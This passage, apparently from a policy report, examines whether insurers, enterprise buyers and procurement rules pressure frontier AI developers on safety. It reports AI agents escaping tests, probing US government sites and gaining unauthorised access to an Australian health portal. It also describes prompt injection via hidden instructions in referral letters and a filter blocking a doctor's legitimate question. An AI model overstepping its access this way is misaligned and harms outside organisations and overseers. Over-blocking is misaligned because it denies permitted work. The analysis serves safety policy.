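| **How insurers learn about a customer** | Mostly questionnaires | Claims files | Inspections by the industry's own institute | Questions and tests of the system in use | They would need deep access to the developer |

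Routine AI losses could fall, as losses from anaesthesia did, if insurers share their data. Trout and colleagues note that much of this data is less sensitive than cyber data, because a record of how often a system invents facts does not help an attacker. Insurers could also use the data to put pressure on developers they do not insure, by charging businesses more if they use a model that causes more claims.

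Suppose an insurer covers 3,000 similar businesses, 1,000 on each of three models. In one year it receives 20 claims from users of each of the first two models and 40 from users of the third. This gap is unlikely to be chance, so the insurer could raise the price for the third group, and some of those businesses might switch. But if each developer replaces its model every four months, the insurer receives only about 13 claims for a single version of the third model, compared with 7 for a rival version. That gap could be chance, and the developers would have replaced both versions before the insurer could tell. Insurers would find out sooner if several of them pooled their data.

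Pressure from insurers would make developers fix the faults that their customers notice, but it would do less about biological weapons, which rarely appear in businesses' insurance claims.

Incidents in which AI agents escape from tests lie between these extremes. An insurer could count them, as with the 80 or more losses of control alleged in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The faults involved, such as weak containment and poor monitoring, could also contribute to a much larger disaster. An insurer that covered damage from a developer's own testing could require sealed test environments and charge more after each escape it learned of. Insurance may have its best chance of reducing severe risk here, but the market is moving away from such coverage. In July 2026 ISO's parent company, Verisk, confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

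For catastrophes, the nuclear comparison fits developers better than the businesses that use their models. CSIS objects that a reactor accident happens at one known site, while a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses with no common regulator. That is a good objection to a nuclear-style scheme for those businesses, but there are even fewer developers than nuclear operators, and an inspector could easily find them.

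Other differences between nuclear power and frontier AI are harder to overcome. One hundred reactors accumulate 400 reactor-years of experience in four years. Five AI developers would need eighty years to accumulate as much, and their models would have changed many times by then. Nuclear operators also stood to lose their own plants, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers to the developer.

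Several parties would also have to share the cost of a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could just about absorb losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, and that governments would have to cover most of anything larger. According to CSIS, they sketch a scheme in which private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million and a pool funded by the AI industry pays the next tens of billions. In a $30 billion disaster, the private insurers would bear less than 2 percent of the loss. Because their losses would be capped at roughly $500 million, they would have good reason to prevent any disaster costing more than that, but no extra reason to prevent the very worst ones.

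The developers in the pool would have that reason, because if five of them split the remaining $29.5 billion equally, each would owe $5.9 billion. They could send inspectors to one another, as the nuclear operators do. But most American electric utilities of the time served separate territories and lost little by letting another company's engineers inspect their plants. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and may refuse to show each other the internal tests and systems an inspector would need to see.

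## Do deployers and buyers act on safety results?

A developer may refuse to let a competitor's inspectors examine its systems, but it needs customers. The businesses and public bodies that buy AI models care about safety when a fault would cost them money. There is much less evidence that they act on the catastrophic risks that the state disclosure laws address.

### How a customer could press a developer

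Before signing a contract, a customer such as a bank can ask how often the model leaks confidential data, who tested this, and whether the bank may read the test report. It can also ask for a *warranty*, a contractual promise that the model meets a stated standard, and for liability terms that make the developer pay if the model doesn't. If the answers are poor, the bank can delay the roll-out, limit what the model may do, or buy from a competitor.

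All of these take time or money, so a customer will use them mainly to avoid losses that it would bear itself.

| Safety result | Who would bear most of the loss | The customer's reason to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Data leaks** | The customer and the people whose data it holds | Strong: it may face fines, lawsuits and lost business |
| **Unreliable agents** | The customer | Strong: it sees the failures in its own work |
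| **Prompt injection**, in which hidden instructions in an email or web page take control of the model | The customer and its clients | Strong, if the model can reach sensitive systems |
| **Agents that break into other organisations' computers** | Those organisations | Mixed: victims may sue the customer over its own agents, but hardly over the developer's tests |
| **Help with biological weapons** | Strangers | Weak |

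Suppose a safer model costs a bank $200,000 a year more than its rival. If it lowers the bank's expected losses from data leaks by $300,000 a year, the bank should buy it. Now suppose its only advantage is better protection against biological misuse, which saves society an expected $10 million a year. If the bank would suffer one part in 100,000 of the harm, its own gain is $100 a year, far less than the extra $200,000. The benefit to society could also be smaller than $10 million, because an attacker could use the less safe model whatever the bank buys.

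Customers have already experienced the first kinds of loss. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA. Trellix, a security company that sells protection against insider incidents, surveyed 600 security chiefs, and 95 percent said an AI agent or other autonomous system had played a part in such an incident at their company in the past year. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) notes that this figure counts any link to an incident and does not show how many incidents were serious.

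### How firms choose models

In a 2024 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, quoted in Willison (2024), 46 percent of companies gave security and safety as a reason for moving to a new model, 44 percent gave price, and 42 percent gave performance. But the survey combined security and safety in one answer, so a company worried about customer data would have given the same answer as one worried about weapons.

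A year later, Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers and found that 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same developer, 23 percent had not changed models, and 11 percent had switched developers. The firm concludes that performance drives these decisions. One month after the release of Claude 4, 45 percent of Anthropic's users in the survey were already using Claude Sonnet 4, which left them little time to study a system card.

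Dataiku, which sells software for managing AI, found that 55 percent of chief information officers had switched models at least once, a much higher figure than Menlo's. The two results are compatible because Menlo counted only changes of developer within one year, while Dataiku counted any change of model at any time. Dataiku's respondents switched mostly to cut costs.

Large companies have also become more trusting of AI developers. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed executives at 100 large companies for the investment firm a16z. About 80 percent were comfortable using models hosted by the developers themselves, up from about 40 percent in March 2024. Some preferred closed models partly because they considered their data safer with them.

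Menlo has invested in Anthropic and a16z has invested in OpenAI, so both have a stake in the market. Neither report includes the number of buyers who had read a system card.

### Purchasing rules and marketplaces

Some public buyers have to ask for safety documents. In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to obtain an acceptable-use policy and a model, system or data card when they buy a large language model. However, the rule implements an order requiring the government's models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, so an official can file the system card without considering what it reports about biological weapons.

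Public buyers in Europe can use voluntary model contract clauses, which a procurement network supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses cover risk management, technical documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity. They focus more on the system the public body is buying than on the AI model underneath it.

The American government requires cloud services to pass a security assessment called FedRAMP, which examines how well a service protects the government's data. It does not test whether an AI model might attack someone else. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to agencies through a FedRAMP-authorised product in August, weeks after one of them took part in an autonomous attack.

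Cloud marketplaces, where many firms compare and buy models, could show customers safety results while they are choosing, as Yelp did with hygiene scores. Microsoft's marketplace has a safety leaderboard that includes a test of knowledge useful for making biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The leaderboard gives buyers a common measure, which the state laws do not. But the test is multiple-choice, so it measures what a model knows, not how much it could help an attacker. There is no public evidence that the ranking has changed what customers buy.

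### What customers did after incidents

Governments have rejected AI suppliers. In February 2025, Australia banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices on security grounds. That August, Wired reported that the US General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, had dropped xAI from a planned deal after its chatbot Grok praised Hitler. The agency reached an agreement with xAI the next month. Political embarrassment and fear of foreign access to data probably mattered more in these cases than any published evaluation.

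No comparable public case has emerged from the incidents of summer 2026. No named customer appears to have said publicly that it delayed, restricted or dropped a frontier model because of a system card. Companies rarely announce such decisions, so some cases may have gone unreported.

The public bodies whose websites OpenAI's agents probed either responded mildly or complained. The Securities and Exchange Commission said the agents had not accessed non-public information, and the Department of Education found no evidence of any impact. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) does not mention either agency reducing its use of OpenAI's products.

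Australia reacted more strongly when an agent gained unauthorised access to files on a Medicare statistics portal in June. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government opened an investigation, expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman and complained that OpenAI had not notified it until September 10. The article mentions no change in Australia's purchases. The incidents affected these bodies as outsiders, so their complaints show little about how OpenAI's paying customers responded.

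The best evidence that customers became more careful comes from two surveys of VentureBeat readers. In July, 75 percent of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said they let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or were building towards it. That figure fell to 56 percent in August, the month after the attack on Hugging Face, while the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20 to 42 percent (Plumb 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

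The surveys do not show why the decline occurred. They used separate groups of volunteers, and the August group had only 140 people. That group also included more people with the final say over purchases, although the decline appeared among them too. Respondents had reason to be careful. Among those whose organisations test AI before release, 61 percent had seen something pass the tests and then fail in front of customers.

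If the decline is real, customers restricted their agents but did not move away from OpenAI. Use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31 to 59 percent between the same two surveys. Restricting agents may protect the customers' systems, but it puts little pressure on OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

Companies also delay adoption for more ordinary reasons. Help Net Security's *AI deployments are stretching enterprise security to its limits* (2026) reports on a survey by the network security firm NetFoundry, which found that security work lengthens AI roll-outs. Only 15 percent of respondents were very confident that their existing tools could protect these systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* reports that a quarter of cybersecurity teams actively use AI agents for defence, and that the others worry about wrong decisions,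 leaked data and whether they could audit what an agent had done. Developers that want to sell to these buyers have a good reason to fix these problems.

### What the EU gives firms that build on a model

European law entitles some customers to information that the public does not get. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that build AI systems on those models. The documentation should help these firms understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties.

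Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, the model's architecture and number of parameters, and the largest input it can take. The developer must also explain which tools a firm needs to integrate the model, and describe the type and origin of the training data. Developers that sign the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice also agree to answer requests for further information that a firm needs for these purposes, normally within 14 days.

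This documentation contains more about how the model works than a typical transparency report does, but it can contain less about the model's dangers. Annex XII does not require evaluation results. The Act requires those, along with details of adversarial testing, in the documentation that developers of the most capable models keep for the European AI Office. A firm building a medical tool therefore has a right to know how long a document the model can read, but may have to rely on the public summaries to learn how the model performed on a bioweapons test.

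The right also belongs only to firms that build AI systems, so a clinic that buys finished software depends on the software company to pass on what it learned from the developer.

### From insurer to customer to developer

Insurers could give customers another reason to demand evidence of safety. An insurer might exclude AI losses from a business's policy, or cover them only if the business can show that its AI systems are safe. The business would then ask the developer for proof. CSIS notes that companies in other markets make similar demands, routinely refusing suppliers that cannot prove they have the right insurance.

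Most customers are small, but insurers could give them more influence over AI developers. A hospital that pays a developer $400,000 a year has little influence alone. If an insurer covers 2,000 such hospitals and asks all of them for the same independent test of prompt injection, $800 million of the developer's annual revenue could depend on that test.

Demand for cover seems strong enough to make this possible. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, over 90 percent said they needed cover for AI risks, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it.

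If an insurer excludes every AI loss, no test result from the developer will restore the cover. If an insurer sets conditions instead, as Beazley does, the customer can answer many questions about its own use of AI without contacting the developer, so the developer may face no pressure. There is no public example of a developer changing a model because a customer passed on an insurer's demand.

### Why developers can resist

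Developers' contracts leave most of the risk with the customer. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and that other developers offer comparable terms. The companies that Wang and colleagues surveyed spent an average of about $7 million a year on models, and about 56 percent of spending went to OpenAI. Under the standard terms, a company with that spending could recover at most about $3.9 million from OpenAI, however large its loss. The broker Gallagher Re says such contracts typically contain no performance warranties.

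Developers offer customers more protection on copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all promise to protect business customers against intellectual property claims. Tomei and colleagues write that AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities to maintain sales. This suggests that developers will accept liability if enough customers hesitate to buy without such protection. According to CSIS, the protection does not cover bodily injury, defamation or AI-driven cyberattacks.

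Even large customers have limited bargaining power because so few companies supply frontier AI. CSIS reports that these customers often accept terms they would refuse from any other kind of vendor, since they would otherwise have to do without it. Smaller firms mostly have to take the standard contract.

Customers have some freedom to switch developers. Wang and colleagues found that 81 percent of large companies were using or testing at least three families of models, up from 68 percent less than a year earlier. Such a company can move some work to another model without finding a new supplier. But companies often use several models because each is better at a different task, so the second model may be a poor substitute. Wang and colleagues also say that switching costs are rising. A company that changes the model behind an agent may have to rewrite its instructions, reconnect its tools and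 repeat its tests.

### A hospital choosing between two models

Suppose a European hospital wants to build a tool that summarises referral letters and drafts replies, and has to choose between models A and B. The tool can read patient records, so a letter with hidden instructions might make it send a record to the wrong person. For each model, the hospital could obtain these documents:

| Document | What the hospital would learn | What it would still not know |
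|---|---|---|
| **Framework and transparency report** | Intended uses, a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, and how far outside evaluators took part | How often the model gets a dosage wrong |
| **System card** | Further test results, perhaps including prompt injection | Whether the two developers' figures are comparable |
| **EU documentation for builders** | How to integrate the model, its input limits, and the type and origin of its training data | How the model did in tests for dangerous capabilities |
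| **Computer security certificate** | Whether the developer's handling of stored data meets a recognised standard | Whether a hidden instruction could make the model reveal that data |
| **Contract** | The price, the rules on data use and the liability limit | How likely a loss is |

None of these documents would tell the hospital whether either developer had reported a serious incident to a government in confidence.

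Suppose A's developer tried each prompt injection attack once and reported in its system card that 2 percent succeeded. B's developer tried each attack ten times, counted it as a success if any attempt worked, and reported 6 percent. A would look safer, but if the attempts were independent, only about 0.6 percent of single attempts succeeded against B. With ten attempts per attack, about 18 percent of attacks would have succeeded against A (1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18). The hospital could not work this out unless both developers stated the number of attempts.

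The buyer would learn more by testing both models inside its own tool. Suppose it sends each model 5,000 letters with hidden instructions, and 50 succeed against model A and 20 against model B. If it expects to receive 50 hostile letters a year and each success would cost $200,000, its expected annual loss is $100,000 with A and $40,000 with B, so it should choose B if the prices are similar.

If the hospital already used A and switching cost $200,000, the $60,000 annual saving would take more than three years to cover that. Both developers would probably have replaced their models by then. The hospital might do better to keep A and require a person to approve every message that contains patient data. That would protect its patients but would not require A's developer to change anything.

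The contract would not help the hospital much after a serious leak. If the hospital paid the developer $400,000 a year and a leak cost $5 million, a liability limit of twelve months' fees would leave the hospital with at least $4.6 million of the loss.

Now suppose both models could help someone plan to acquire a biological weapon, but only B's developer has installed a strict filter against such requests. The hospital may notice the filter only when it blocks a doctor's legitimate question about a dangerous infection, and that would give the hospital a reason to prefer A.
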